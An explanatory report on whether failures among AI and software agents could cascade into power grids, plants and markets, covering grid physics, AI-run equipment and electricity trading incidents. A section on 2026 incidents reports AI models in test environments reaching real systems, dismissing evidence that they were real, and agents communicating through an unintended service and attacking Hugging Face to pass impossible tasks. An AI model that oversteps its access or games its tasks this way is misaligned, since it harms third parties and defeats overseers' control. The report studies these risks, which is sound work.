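# Can failures among software agents spread to power grids, industry, supply chains and the military?

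## What is the claim, and how can software failures reach physical systems?

A software agent is a program that chooses and carries out actions towards a goal without a person approving each step. Simple ones have traded shares for decades. An AI agent is a software agent whose choices come from a learned model, usually a large language model. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026), a study for the Australian government, reports that by August 2026 organisations were using AI agents to process documents, answer customers and write code, and that some agents were dealing with unknown counterparties on the open internet.

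An emergent failure occurs when many programs act on the same markets and platforms and their interaction does harm, even though no single program is faulty. The claim is that such a failure among software agents could spread from markets and digital platforms to power grids, industrial plants, supply chains or military decisions, and cause a catastrophe there. Nobody has seen this happen. Most of the relevant evidence comes from ordinary automation, such as trading algorithms and grid controls, and it is hard to judge how much of it applies to AI agents.

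### A fictional cascade

*Agentic AI Could Improve Everything or Cascade into Doom*, an essay published in November 2025 on security technologist Bruce Schneier's website, Schneier on Security, opens with a fictional disaster set in July 2028. The scenario is useful because it spells out a whole chain of events, and each step depends on an assumption that can be checked against evidence.

| Link | What happens in the story | What has to be true |
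|---|---|---|
| Outage | A minor bug disables a provider that many large internet services use to manage traffic | The services have no ready substitute |
| Stampede | Companies' AI agents start up servers at other cloud firms | The agents react alike and at the same time |
| Lockout | Agents at those firms suspect a cyberattack, refuse new customers and slow down existing ones | The defences cannot tell a rush of customers from an attack |
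| Power surge | Companies switch to servers on their own premises and electricity demand jumps | The extra demand is large for the grid and arrives quickly |
| Blackouts | AI agents at power utilities impose rolling blackouts | Utilities let such agents cut off customers |
| Stalled traffic | Millions of self-driving vehicles pull over, trapping ambulances and fire engines | The vehicles cannot carry on without the cloud |
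| Market turmoil | Small investors' trading agents chase the price swings until all markets close | Existing limits on trading do not calm prices sooner |

In the story, hundreds of people die and share prices lose trillions of dollars. The author grants that experts could quibble with the details. On its face, the power surge is the least plausible step. Moving a computing job from one building to another moves its electricity demand too, so total demand rises only to the extent that the abandoned servers keep drawing power or the new ones use more of it for the same work.

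The general point survives this. Every agent in the chain does what its owner set it up to do, and the damage comes from the combination. Without the particulars, a catastrophe of this kind needs four things:

1. Many programs fail together.
2. Some route carries the failure to physical equipment, or to the people who run it.
3. The firebreaks do not hold. A firebreak is any barrier, whether physical, technical, legal or human, that stops a failure in one system from passing to the next.
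4. The harm lasts. Most people can sit out an hour without power.

Because all four conditions are necessary, their probabilities multiply. If each had a one-in-five chance of being met once the earlier ones had been, the chance of all four being met would be 1 in 625. These numbers are only an illustration, and a shared cause could make several conditions more likely at once. For example, the outage that sets the programs off might also cut the data links that engineers need for repairs.

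### Why many programs might fail together

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025), a report from the Cooperative AI Foundation, gives the fullest argument for the first condition. It lists seven factors that make groups of AI agents risky, two of which directly concern cascades.

One is network effects. Trade, transport and communication are all networks, and AI agents are taking over positions in them that people used to hold. Hammond and colleagues expect this to make the networks faster, more densely connected and, because software is easy to copy, larger. A program can then work as intended locally while contributing to serious harm across the network. In a small experiment, they had the language model GPT-3.5 repeatedly rewrite 100 news articles in different styles and tested after each round how well it could answer factual questions about the originals.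 Correct answers fell from about 96% to under 60% by the eighth rewrite, although nobody had attacked the system and no part had malfunctioned. Deliberate attacks can spread much further. Hammond and colleagues cite work by Gu and others in which one doctored image spread malicious instructions through a simulated network of up to a million agents. The number of steps grew only with the logarithm of the population, so doubling the number of agents added a roughly constant amount of time.

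Similarity among agents makes this worse. Only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, so many agents that look different may run on the same few models and share their blind spots. In *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems*, Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues (2025) use the term "monoculture collapse" for what happens when agents built on similar models fail on the same inputs. They stress that this can happen even within one organisation that controls and has checked every agent.

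The other factor is destabilising dynamics, which arise when programs keep adjusting to one another. In a feedback loop, a system's output returns to it as input, and a small disturbance can grow with each pass. The standard example is the flash crash of 6 May 2010, when the US stock market lost roughly $1 trillion in 15 minutes. According to the more recent research that Hammond and colleagues cite, high-frequency trading algorithms did not start the crash but contributed to it by exploiting the temporary imbalances.

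The flash crash met the first of the four conditions and little else. It had no obvious route to machinery. A temporary halt in trading contained it, and prices regained most of the loss that afternoon. The crash also involved algorithms far simpler than today's AI agents. As of 2025, Hammond and colleagues knew of no case in which leading AI systems had shown truly chaotic dynamics, and most research on the question had used small, abstract games. Their argument gives good reason to expect correlated failures among AI agents, but much less basis for estimating how often such failures would be large.

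Expert opinion does not settle the matter. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round survey of 272 experts on 24 AI risks, conducted in late 2025. It was a Delphi study, in which experts see one another's anonymous answers and may revise their own. One participant wrote that multi-agent systems are "more a catalyst of other risks than particular risk on their own", though this was not a finding of the study. Another feared that society would come to depend so heavily on millions of agents that nobody could switch them off to find a fault.

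The catalyst view seems more accurate for physical harm. A burst of agent activity can trigger a failure and make it spread quickly, but the amount of damage depends on existing weaknesses in grids, hospitals or command systems. The second comment is more relevant to the fourth condition, because a system that nobody dares to switch off is hard to repair.

### Five routes to the physical world

A software failure can reach physical systems most directly through a command to an actuator, a device that turns a signal into physical action, such as a valve, a circuit breaker or a motor drive. The computers and networks that monitor and run physical equipment are called operational technology, to distinguish them from office and internet systems. In closed-loop control, software reads the sensors and moves the actuators with no person approving each action. Household thermostats and much of a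 chemical plant work this way. If software sends a wrong command in such a plant, a safety instrumented system may still intervene. This is a separate set of sensors, logic and actuators used only to bring the plant to a safe state.

Software can affect a machine it has no access to if the machine responds to a price. A battery might charge when electricity is cheap and sell when it is expensive, and an electric car or a factory furnace can follow the same rule. An error in the price then changes the physical load. The danger is herding, in which many devices do the same thing at once because they follow the same signal or run similar software. Help Net Security's *When AI agents interact, risk can emerge without warning* summarises a scenario of this type from researchers at the Fraunhofer Institute for Open Communication Systems. In the scenario, agents operate at the level of the household,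 the aggregator (a company that pools many small customers), the nation and the cross-border market, and market signals and coordination among the agents affect both prices and grid stability. Because the scenario is hypothetical, it shows how such a failure could happen but not how often.

A third route is the electricity that devices and computers draw. A program that starts or stops a million machines changes demand on the grid, even if its author never considered the grid. The power surge in the fictional cascade takes this route. Unlike the price route, it does not require an electricity market. A software update or a shift in computing work would be enough.

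Software failures can also disrupt physical services that depend on the software. A hospital, an airline or a port can stop operating because its booking, login or mapping system has failed, even though no machine has received a wrong command. Stalled traffic is another example. The severity of the disruption depends largely on whether staff can switch to paper, telephones or local controls.

The last route is through people. Grid operators, dispatchers and military officers act on what their screens show, and Hammond and colleagues note that AI systems already recommend actions to commanders in battle. They also cite research by Raman and others on how coordinated misinformation about energy use could lead the public to destabilize a power grid and even cause a blackout. People who call an automated system safe are often counting on human approval to stop failures from spreading. Approval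 does this only if the person has time to question what the screen shows and an independent way to check it.

### Coupling and sealed-off markets

How far a failure travels along any of these routes depends on coupling, which is how much and how quickly a change in one system forces a change in another. The sociologist Charles Perrow made the idea famous in *Normal Accidents* (1984), a book that grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant. In a tightly coupled system, steps follow one another without a pause and in a fixed order, with little spare stock or time and often only one way to get the job done. A warehouse with three weeks of supplies can keep operating for about three weeks with a broken ordering program, so it is loosely coupled to that program. A power grid is tightly coupled because it has only seconds to absorb a failure.

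Perrow thought tight coupling was most dangerous in complex systems, where parts affect one another in ways that operators have not foreseen. Problems in these systems spread before anyone understands them, and adding a safety device can create another unforeseen interaction. Other researchers, notably Todd La Porte and colleagues at Berkeley, replied that organisations such as air traffic control run demanding systems for years with very few serious accidents, through training, redundancy and constant attention to small errors. Both sides are partly right, but the reply depends on skilled people who can step in, and fast software agents leave them less time to do so.

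Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025), in *Virtual Agent Economies*, apply a related idea to markets in which AI agents deal with one another. They call such a market a "sandbox economy" and classify it by whether people designed it or it emerged on its own, and by how permeable its boundary with the human economy is, meaning how much events on one side influence the other. A perfectly sealed market would be useless, since agents have to buy and sell things that people want. But a market can be partly sealed, for instance by giving agents their own currency and having people oversee its exchange for ordinary money.

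Tomašev and colleagues assume that, without deliberate change, a vast and probably permeable agent economy will emerge by accident. Permeability results from everyone's combined choices, so no company can lower it alone. The crisis they describe is a flash crash that spreads into the human economy and causes widespread financial harm. Such a failure would affect people's savings, but it would damage a substation or a water pump only if it also travelled through one of the five routes and the safeguards around that equipment failed.

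Those safeguards may have to provide most of the protection. Reid and colleagues write in their 2026 study that no central authority governs agents in open environments, and that effective controls are increasingly beyond the reach of the organisation that deploys the agents.

### Grid frequency

The power grid is the most tightly coupled system that most software will ever interact with, as its frequency shows. Mains electricity is alternating current, which reverses direction many times a second. It completes 50 cycles a second, or 50 hertz (Hz), in Europe and most of the world, and 60 in North America. Large generators in coal, gas, nuclear and hydroelectric stations spin in step across the whole connected grid, and their speed sets the frequency.

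A grid's wires store almost no energy, so operators must keep supply equal to demand from second to second, a task called balancing. When a power station suddenly disconnects, customers keep drawing power, and the missing energy comes from the spinning machines connected to the grid, which slow down, and the frequency falls. If demand drops suddenly, the machines speed up and the frequency rises.

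The initial rate of change follows from a short formula:

initial rate of change = f0 × ΔP / (2 × stored rotational energy)

Here f0 is the normal frequency and ΔP is the sudden gap between supply and demand. If a 50 Hz grid whose machines store 120 gigawatt-seconds of rotational energy loses 1 gigawatt of supply, about the output of a large nuclear reactor, its frequency starts to fall at 50 × 1 / (2 × 120), or about 0.21 Hz per second.

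The formula includes a 2 because the energy of a spinning mass grows with the square of its speed, so losing a small percentage of its energy reduces its speed by half that percentage. In the first second, the machines lose 1 of their 120 gigawatt-seconds of energy, or 0.83%. Their speed falls by about 0.42%, which lowers the 50 Hz frequency by 0.21 Hz.

If the machines stored half as much energy, the same loss would make the frequency start falling twice as fast. This matters more as grids replace large generators with solar panels and batteries, which connect through electronics and have no spinning mass. The formula gives only the starting rate, since automatic controls soon raise output elsewhere. But a fall of a few tenths of a hertz is already a large disturbance on a grid of that size, and the first defences have to be automatic because a control-room operator would hardly have time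 to read an alarm, understand it and act before the fall had happened.

ΔP can have any cause, which matters for the claim about software agents. If a million devices each switch on one kilowatt at the same instant, the initial effect is the same as losing that reactor.

### What counts as a catastrophe

Writers on AI risk use "catastrophic" for events of very different sizes. California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act of September 2025 (SB 53) sets a low threshold. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, a "catastrophic risk" is a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's frontier model will materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage or loss. A frontier model is, roughly, a general-purpose model trained with more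 than 10^26 computing operations.

The definition also requires the harm to arise from a single incident in which a frontier model does one of three things: gives expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; commits a cyberattack or an act such as murder, assault, extortion or theft without meaningful human oversight; or evades the control of its developer or user. No agent in the fictional cascade does any of these. Each follows its owner's wishes, so the event would probably fall outside the law even though hundreds of people die.

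The law was too narrow to cover the OpenAI hack of July 2026 (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). California is still deciding how to implement the law, and Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) argue in *Trust but Verify* that those choices affect AI governance in the rest of the United States and abroad. From January 2027, the law requires a yearly review of its definitions of "frontier model" and the two classes of developer, but not of "catastrophic risk".

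Writing on global catastrophic risk uses a far higher threshold. In *Global Catastrophic Risks* (2008), Nick Bostrom and Milan Ćirković suggested that ten million deaths would clearly qualify and ten thousand would not. Ten million is 200,000 times California's figure. Saeri and colleagues used a threshold in between, defining a catastrophe as, for example, more than a million deaths or at least $100 billion in losses. Their experts gave each of the 24 risks, including multi-agent risks, at least a 5% chance of reaching that level by 2030, even with pragmatic safeguards.

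That 5% should be read with caution. The experts rated only risks within their own fields, and Saeri and colleagues warn that specialists tend to rate extreme outcomes as more likely than practised forecasters do. The scale is also uneven. One of its examples of catastrophic damage to infrastructure is several countries without power. Read literally, that would include the Iberian blackout of April 2025, though it killed far fewer than a million people.

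What it takes to meet the four conditions depends on the threshold. A day of serious failures on one grid or in one region's hospitals could exceed the Californian thresholds. Ten million deaths would require a failure across many regions at once, lasting long enough for water, food and medicine to run short.

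## How much control over machinery do AI agents have today?

An AI agent can send a wrong command to a valve or a circuit breaker only if someone has connected it to that equipment. A few companies have done this, mostly with small learned models that each run one part of one plant. The large language models behind most AI agents usually answer operators' questions, run studies and draft documents rather than control equipment.

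### From the valve to the office

Automated plants and grids run on several layers of software, and how much harm an AI system could do by itself depends largely on which layer it works at.

| Layer | In a chemical plant | On a power grid | Usual time to act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equipment | Valves, pumps, thermometers | Circuit breakers, generators, meters | Depends on the machine |
| Local controllers | Programs that hold a temperature or a liquid level | Relays that disconnect a faulty line | Milliseconds to seconds |
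| Control room | Alarms and screens, operators who change targets | Alarms and screens, instructions to power stations | Seconds to minutes |
| Planning | Production schedules, maintenance plans | Demand forecasts, studies of possible faults | Hours to months |
| Business software | Orders, accounts, email | Billing, customer service | Hours to months |

A controller tries to hold a target called a set-point, such as 80°C in a tank. It repeatedly compares the thermometer reading with the set-point and opens or closes a steam valve to narrow the gap. Operators change set-points but seldom touch the valve. An error in business software therefore has to get past several other programs or people before it moves any machinery.

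AI can take part in this to three degrees:

1. The AI advises, and an operator decides whether to act.
2. The AI changes set-points within limits. Nobody approves each change, but a conventional controller still moves the valve and rejects any target outside a permitted range.
3. The AI commands the actuator directly, which is closed-loop control in the full sense.

An AI agent that only recommends set-points can end up controlling them in practice, because an operator who has accepted 200 good recommendations in a row may stop checking them.

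Limits on set-points also protect only the site that has them. Suppose 1,000 factories each let an AI system vary the factory's electricity use by 1 megawatt, which is harmless at any one site. If a shared fault made them all cut back at once, the grid would lose 1 gigawatt of demand, an imbalance as large as losing a large nuclear reactor would cause.

### Where AI already runs equipment

Google's data centres are the best-known case of AI adjusting set-points. The company first used AI to recommend cooling settings to its staff. In August 2018, Google and its AI laboratory DeepMind announced that the system was applying the settings itself. Every five minutes, it took readings from thousands of sensors, predicted how combinations of settings would affect energy use, and chose the combination that would use the least energy while meeting a list of safety constraints. The data centre's own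 control system checked each instruction before carrying it out, and operators could take over at any time. Google also limited the AI to a narrower operating range than the equipment could handle. By the company's own figures, the energy savings grew from about 12% to about 30% over nine months.

In early 2022, a system from Yokogawa, a Japanese maker of control systems, ran part of a distillation process for 35 days at a chemical plant that now belongs to ENEOS Materials. It directly set valves that operators had been setting by hand, and it had to keep liquid levels within range while using as much waste heat as possible. The system used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. ENEOS Materials adopted it for routine use in 2023.

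A 35-day trial can show that a controller is stable in normal operation, but it reveals little about rare faults. A fault that occurs once in ten years has about a 1% chance of occurring in a given 35-day period. The later years of routine use are better evidence, although the public knows about them mainly from the companies involved. Yokogawa has since announced a deployment of several such agents at an Aramco gas plant in Saudi Arabia. The seller's announcement is weaker evidence than an operating record, which would show how often operators took over and what the system did when a sensor failed.

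The Google and ENEOS systems are AI agents in the sense used here, but narrow ones. Neither could take on a new task or negotiate with another company's software. Turmoil among trading programs could not affect them unless someone fed them market data.

General-purpose models are also gaining the ability to operate equipment. In August 2026 Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, opened a research preview of its Model Hardware Standard to a first group of research laboratories and advanced manufacturers. The standard is a shared specification that lets AI agents operate several instruments in parallel, such as microscopes, robotic arms and liquid handlers, which dispense small volumes of fluid. Anthropic's argument for it is that laboratories and factories typically spend weeks or months connecting their hardware, because most devices do not communicate with each other and specialists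 must build each link. The company is also helping manufacturers add the connection to existing products, according to Fortune (2026), and intends the standard to work with any developer's model. eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic MHS Lets AI Agents Control Machines, Raising Security Questions* (2026) identifies permissions and monitoring as issues that users will have to settle.

A robotic arm in a laboratory cannot black out a city, but the standard matters because it makes machines easier to connect. One-off connections are laborious to build, and a program that can operate one factory's equipment usually cannot operate another's. This has accidentally limited how far failures can spread, and a common interface weakens that protection.

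### What grid operators and utilities use AI for

Grid operators have been more cautious. The Electric Reliability Council of Texas (ERCOT), which manages about 90% of the state's electricity load, gives an unusually full account of its work in *Artificial Intelligence and Machine Learning* (2025). As of August 2025, ERCOT used machine learning to forecast, from two hours to a week ahead, how much charge the batteries on its grid would hold and how much power large flexible customers would draw. It was also developing a second tool to look for errors in market prices, and neither tool sends commands to equipment.

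A forecast can still do harm if it shows the batteries half full when they are nearly empty, because operators may count on power the batteries can't supply. Conventional software has the same weakness. ERCOT traced most of its pricing anomalies to wrong data entering the program that sets how much each power station should produce. Some of these problems could go unnoticed for more than six months.

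ERCOT proposed using language models only to support staff. It suggested that a model could recommend actions in an emergency, including load shedding, which means deliberately cutting off some customers to save the rest of the grid. Only one human decision would then separate the model's recommendation from a blackout, though the blackout might be necessary. ERCOT also had doubts about the models because they have seen little specialist data on power systems, are not adapted to physical principles, and are not reliable enough for critical applications. It faced obstacles of its own as well, since much of its data was incomplete or scattered across departments and few of its staff had experience of machine learning.

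Utilities elsewhere describe similar uses. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector*, a collection of trade-press articles, lists forecasting, vegetation management (keeping trees away from power lines), demand response and the coordination of small generators and batteries. Demand response, which means getting customers to change their electricity use when the grid needs it, can shift physical load without anyone in a control room operating a switch.

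Even regulators have difficulty establishing how many of these systems act without approval. *New York audits utility AI use, cites risk in ‘growing dependency’* (Walton, 2026) reports that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission ordered electricity, gas and water utilities to list every use of AI in their operations within 60 days. The commission's concerns included hallucinations (confident false statements), misconfiguration, cyberattacks and "functional brittleness". The uses it already knew of were modest, such as predicting outages and analysing drone images of vegetation.

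The order defines an AI system as one that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions", so the inventories will mix forecasting tools with systems that act on their own. Most adoption figures have the same problem. A utility could report 40 uses of AI, none of which can open a circuit breaker, while another could report a single use that controls a thousand batteries. A count useful for assessing the risk of cascades would sort systems by degree of involvement and by how many megawatts each can control.

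Poor records are another reason for utilities to hold back from giving AI agents control. *Utilities turn to AI to manage rising power demand* (Wilden, 2026) cites an expert who thought that most utilities would be unable to trace afterwards which information an AI system had used, how it had acted or why. This is one person's judgement, not a survey result. If it is right, poor records would affect how long a failure lasts as well as whether one occurs, because engineers who cannot tell why a system acted have no good basis for deciding when to switch it back on.

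Federal funding is pushing in the opposite direction, though so far it has gone mostly to research. The Genesis Mission is the US Department of Energy's programme to speed up science with AI. The department's *Secretary of Energy Chris Wright Announces First Genesis Mission Projects Selected* (2026) lists 278 projects, with 168 led by universities and only 19 by companies. The largest is a three-year, $60 million effort to build nuclear facilities faster and run them more cheaply. By October the total had reached 297, according to the department's *Energy Department Announces New Genesis Mission Awards to Advance Super Intelligence* (2026).

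One of the programme's 26 challenges covers grid planning, the connection of new users and generators, operations and security. The Department of Energy hopes to make decisions in these areas 20 to 100 times faster, and Brookhaven National Laboratory's version of the announcement adds a target of up to 10% better cost and reliability. According to the think tank IFP, the challenge builds on existing work in grid modelling and simulation. A typical award will pay for a planning tool that assesses thousands of scenarios of demand, technology and extreme weather (ASU News, *ASU awarded DOE Genesis Mission grant for electrical grid reliability research*, 2026). Larson's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* (2026) mentions other projects that come closer to the control room, with tools that support operators in real time.

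Faster analysis puts pressure on the people who check it. Suppose a study takes 100 minutes and an engineer needs another hour to review it. If AI cuts the study to one minute, the total falls from 160 minutes to 61, which is only about 2.6 times faster. Nearly all the remaining time is spent on review, so anyone who wants the promised hundredfold gain will be tempted to shorten or skip the review.

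### Influence without a connection

AI can also affect machinery through what it writes. The Electric Power Research Institute (EPRI, 2026) demonstrated several such assistants in March. One answers plain-English questions about control-room alarms, and its latest version suggests basic actions. Another, Raphson, carries out planning studies. An engineer sets an objective and approves a scope of work, and Raphson then starts a "swarm" of AI agents to do the work.

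One of Raphson's agents specialises in protection. It simulates short circuits, checks that relays work properly together and updates their settings. A protective relay monitors a power line and trips it (disconnects it automatically) when the current or voltage indicates a fault. The settings determine how large a disturbance the relay allows and for how long. A relay that is too sensitive trips healthy lines, while with one that is too slow, equipment burns out or a relay further away cuts off a larger area.

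An agent that writes relay settings influences circuit breakers it has no connection to. EPRI describes the trials of its protection tools as research experiments, and an engineer reviews the results. But a wrong setting can pass review and go unnoticed for years until a fault exposes it.

The same design also makes mistakes easier to repeat. The agents store solutions that worked to reuse them later, and Raphson can run on several widely used commercial models. A plausible but wrong solution could end up in many relays and lead to what engineers call a common-cause failure, in which several supposedly independent components fail for the same reason. Such failures are especially troublesome in protection because grids rely on a second relay to act when the first does not.

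Siemens and other suppliers sell AI assistants that draft programs for industrial controllers, and plants can use any language model to revise their operating procedures. Testing catches many errors, but if the same model writes both the code and the tests, both may fail to cover the same situation.

### Agents that reached real systems in 2026

The main safeguard against an AI agent is often the assumption that it isn't connected to anything important. In 2026, two leading AI companies discovered that this assumption was wrong in their own test environments.

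Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes a review of 141,006 test runs, which found three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The models had been told that they were in a simulation with no internet access, but the connection was open, and neither Anthropic nor the partner that built the tests knew. The two affected organisations that Anthropic had managed to contact had not noticed anything either.

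Anthropic later found a fourth incident and searched about 481 million transcripts without finding others as serious. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026), Anthropic concluded that none of the four would have happened if the isolation had been real. In July it had attributed the incidents largely to the models' reasonable mistake about their surroundings, but by September it thought the models' reasoning had been biased towards dismissing evidence that the systems were real. When researchers recreated the most serious case in a simulation, the model involved, Claude Mythos 5, took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, and two newer models did so about 30% of the time.

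This kind of bias would be dangerous around machinery. Engineers test control software on simulators that imitate the plant's screens and signals as closely as possible, so an agent may struggle to tell a simulator from the real plant. If the agent tends to treat real equipment as simulated, a mistake in the wiring between simulator and plant becomes much more serious.

The OpenAI incident in July was larger and more relevant to collective failure. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), by the independent evaluator METR, found that roughly 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to isolate from one another, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 of them then attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Many had been given tasks that were accidentally impossible and were looking for ways to get a passing score anyway.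 Two METR staff and one outside researcher investigated at OpenAI for six days and relied heavily on AI tools to read the transcripts, so the finer details are somewhat uncertain.

The agents communicated through an internal service that they needed for ordinary work and that nobody had intended for messaging. Plants and utilities also have shared services, such as update servers and login systems, which may be missing from a diagram that shows two programs as separate. The agents also had a common reason to misbehave, because many of them had received faulty tasks at once. Individual agents joined the attack despite recognising that it was outside their tasks, so the incident was not purely an emergent failure. But it shows that a large group of AI agents can go wrong together within days, which had previously been explored mostly in theory and small experiments.

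The reported targets in all these cases were digital: company databases, online accounts, a software repository and Hugging Face's servers. No agent is reported to have moved a valve or a breaker. To do that, an agent would also have had to get past whatever separates industrial controllers from the internet. Anthropic ran its tests without the safeguards on its released models and instructed the models to break into something. The company thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. In a separate incident at the UK AI Security Institute, the testers had deliberately given the model internet access, so there was no failure of isolation, according to Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026).

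### How fast control could spread

The clearest reason to give AI more control is to save money. A saving like Google's repeats every year, while much of the installation work is done only once. Staff shortages are another reason. ERCOT mentions workforce constraints in the power industry, and EPRI is building an assistant for one type of grid simulation partly because specialists in it are hard to find.

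The need for fast response is a fairly weak reason to give language models control of a grid, because relays and generator controls already handle the fastest jobs. In the earlier example of a grid that loses a large reactor, frequency starts to fall at 0.21 Hz per second. If nothing else intervened, it would drop by about 1 Hz in the five seconds a language model might take to answer. Small learned controllers can react much faster, but they have to outperform simple devices that engineers understand well. AI can help more with decisions that take minutes, such as how to reroute power after a line has failed.

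Deployment is slow partly because industrial equipment often lasts 20 to 40 years. If owners replaced their controllers at a steady pace over 30 years, only about a sixth would change in any five-year period. Certification adds delay because assessors approve a specific design, and a model that keeps learning changes after approval. Liability is another deterrent, since the owner of a chemical plant might save a few per cent on energy but would face ruinous claims after an explosion. Utilities are cautious about new technology in general, and *Why can't utilities innovate?* (Roberts, 2026) describes them as all wanting to be third in line to try it.

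These constraints are most effective at slowing the use of AI in the controllers closest to the equipment. They do much less to slow its use for advice, forecasts, relay settings and code, which requires no new hardware and often no new certificate. This indirect influence will probably spread well before direct control does. A utility can add an advisory tool to a 30-year-old control room within weeks, and its operators may rely on it long before anyone would let it operate a breaker.

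## Can automated electricity trading unbalance a power grid?

Electricity trading has unbalanced power grids by a gigawatt or more. In Germany in June 2019, companies sold power they did not have. In the Netherlands in 2024, batteries and other fast equipment reacted at the same time to the same published data. Neither episode caused a blackout, and the authorities did not attribute either to AI agents. Both disturbances reached the grid through trades and prices, and no equipment received a wrong command.

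### Who pays for an imbalance

European companies trade electricity for delivery in a particular period, often a quarter of an hour, and the trading follows a fixed sequence.

| Stage | When | What happens |
|---|---|---|
| Day-ahead market | The day before delivery | Producers and suppliers bid for each period of the next day |
| Intraday market | From the previous afternoon until shortly before delivery | Companies correct their positions as forecasts change or plants fail |
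| Balancing market | During delivery | The grid operator pays for extra or reduced output to close the remaining gap |
| Settlement | After delivery | The grid operator charges or pays each company for its deviation |

Every connection to the grid belongs to the account of a company called a balance responsible party. Germany has more than a thousand such companies, according to *Passive balancing through intraday trading* (Koch and Maskos, 2020). In each quarter-hour, the power an account generates and buys has to match the power it consumes and sells. If a supplier has bought 100 MW but its customers use 110 MW, the transmission system operator, which runs the high-voltage grid, covers the missing 10 MW from its reserves. These are power stations, batteries and large consumers that it pays to change their output or consumption on request. The operator then charges the supplier for the shortfall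 at the imbalance price.

Under single pricing, the standard method in Europe, a company whose deviation helps the grid receives the same price that companies pay when their deviations make the imbalance worse. If the grid is short and a wind farm produces 10 MW more than it sold, the grid operator pays the wind farm. In German data from January 2016 to September 2018, Koch and Maskos found that the imbalance price was above the intraday price in about 90% of the quarter-hours when the grid was short, and below it in about 95% of those with a surplus. A company that could guess the state of the grid would usually profit from being out of balance in the opposite direction, although German rules forbade doing this on purpose.

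An electricity trade made shortly before delivery usually requires somebody to adjust equipment, whereas a share trade only changes who owns the share. If a battery owner sells 50 MW at 13:50 for the quarter-hour starting at 14:00, the battery has to discharge at 14:00. If it doesn't, the grid is 50 MW short and the operator has to use its reserves. Traders can cancel one deal with an opposite one, so equipment has to be adjusted only for their net positions.

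### How batteries bid in Australia

Australia's National Electricity Market, which covers the eastern and south-eastern states, works differently. The Australian Energy Market Operator (AEMO) collects bids from power stations and large batteries. Every five minutes, its dispatch program selects the cheapest combination that meets demand and sends each plant a target.

A battery can switch from charging to discharging almost instantly, but it holds only a few hours of energy and wears with each use. Deciding when to use it is too complicated for a small trading team to do well around the clock. WattClarity's *Bidding algorithms*, a guest article by Declan Kelly of the energy retailer Flow Power, reports that every large battery in the market uses some form of bidding software, such as Tesla's Autobidder or Fluence's Mosaic. The software forecasts when electricity will be most valuable, bids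 accordingly, revises its bids as conditions change, and carries out AEMO's instructions. An average 100 MW battery earned about A$15 million in 2024, so slightly better software can be worth a lot of money.

These programs are software agents because nobody approves each bid, though owners still set limits and overall strategy. Some owners hold their battery as part of a larger portfolio and others have sold its capacity under long contracts, so two owners may use the same software differently. Kelly also argues that herding partly corrects itself. If most batteries follow the same strategy, they flatten the price spikes they profit from, and an owner can earn more by doing something else. This argument is reasonable for strategy, but it doesn't apply to a shared software fault, which would affect owners whatever their incentives.

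Australian regulators have concentrated on two other concerns. One is the growing number of revised bids, or rebids, which make the market harder to police and possibly harder to forecast. Batteries, wind, solar and pooled customer equipment already accounted for more than 40% of rebids in 2021. The other is tacit collusion, in which programs learn to keep prices high without any agreement between their owners. Kelly considers this unlikely in such a large and varied market. Either problem would cost customers money without necessarily disturbing the balance between supply and demand, because AEMO's program receives all the bids before power moves and selects only as much power as the grid needs.

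### When the market program had the wrong numbers

This central selection protects against a rush of identical bids only if the dispatch program has correct data. Many Australian wind and solar farms send AEMO their own forecasts of what they can produce, often from a specialist supplier. On 19 August 2025, from 11:45 to 12:15, the forecasts of 34 plants were wrongly set to zero. AEMO attributed this to a software update at one such supplier in its declaration of a scheduling error, which McArdle (2025) reproduces in *AEMO declares Scheduling Error*.

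AEMO's program therefore gave those plants a target of zero and scheduled others to meet the demand. Many of the 34 kept producing almost as much as before, because the zero was only an estimate of what they could generate and did not oblige them to stop. This left the grid with about 1,550 MW too much power. AEMO's account, quoted in WattClarity's *AEMO frequency monitoring report provides some details of frequency event* (2025), puts the surplus at about 1,700 MW at one point. The frequency rose above the normal band's upper limit of 50.15 Hz at 11:52, peaked at 50.21 Hz at 12:06, and took about 19 minutes in all to return and settle.

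The disturbance ended when the supplier withdrew all its forecasts. AEMO's systems then switched automatically to AEMO's own forecasts, and AEMO increased the reserves that correct small deviations. The defences worked well, keeping the frequency within 0.06 Hz of the normal band even though the excess was larger than the output of a big nuclear reactor. The event was still a clear common-cause failure, in which a single update at a company that ran no power stations misdirected a whole market. No AI agent was involved, and the bidding programs worked correctly.

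AEMO described the event as a system-level failure beyond its control and noted that Australia's frequency standards had no explicit requirement for this kind of disturbance. Grid operators normally prepare for the loss of their largest single unit, a category that did not cover 34 plants going wrong together. AEMO has asked the body that sets reliability standards to consider creating a category for such events.

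WattClarity's *Four big Non-Conformances at Wind Farms* (2026) describes another frequency spike, on 10 April 2026, just before four wind farms in Victoria strayed far from their dispatch targets. WattClarity called the timing a coincidence and only wondered whether there was a "gremlin in the works". The wind farms might have been responding to the high frequency, since plants can reduce output automatically when frequency rises. This event is therefore much weaker evidence about software than the one in August.

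### Germany in June 2019

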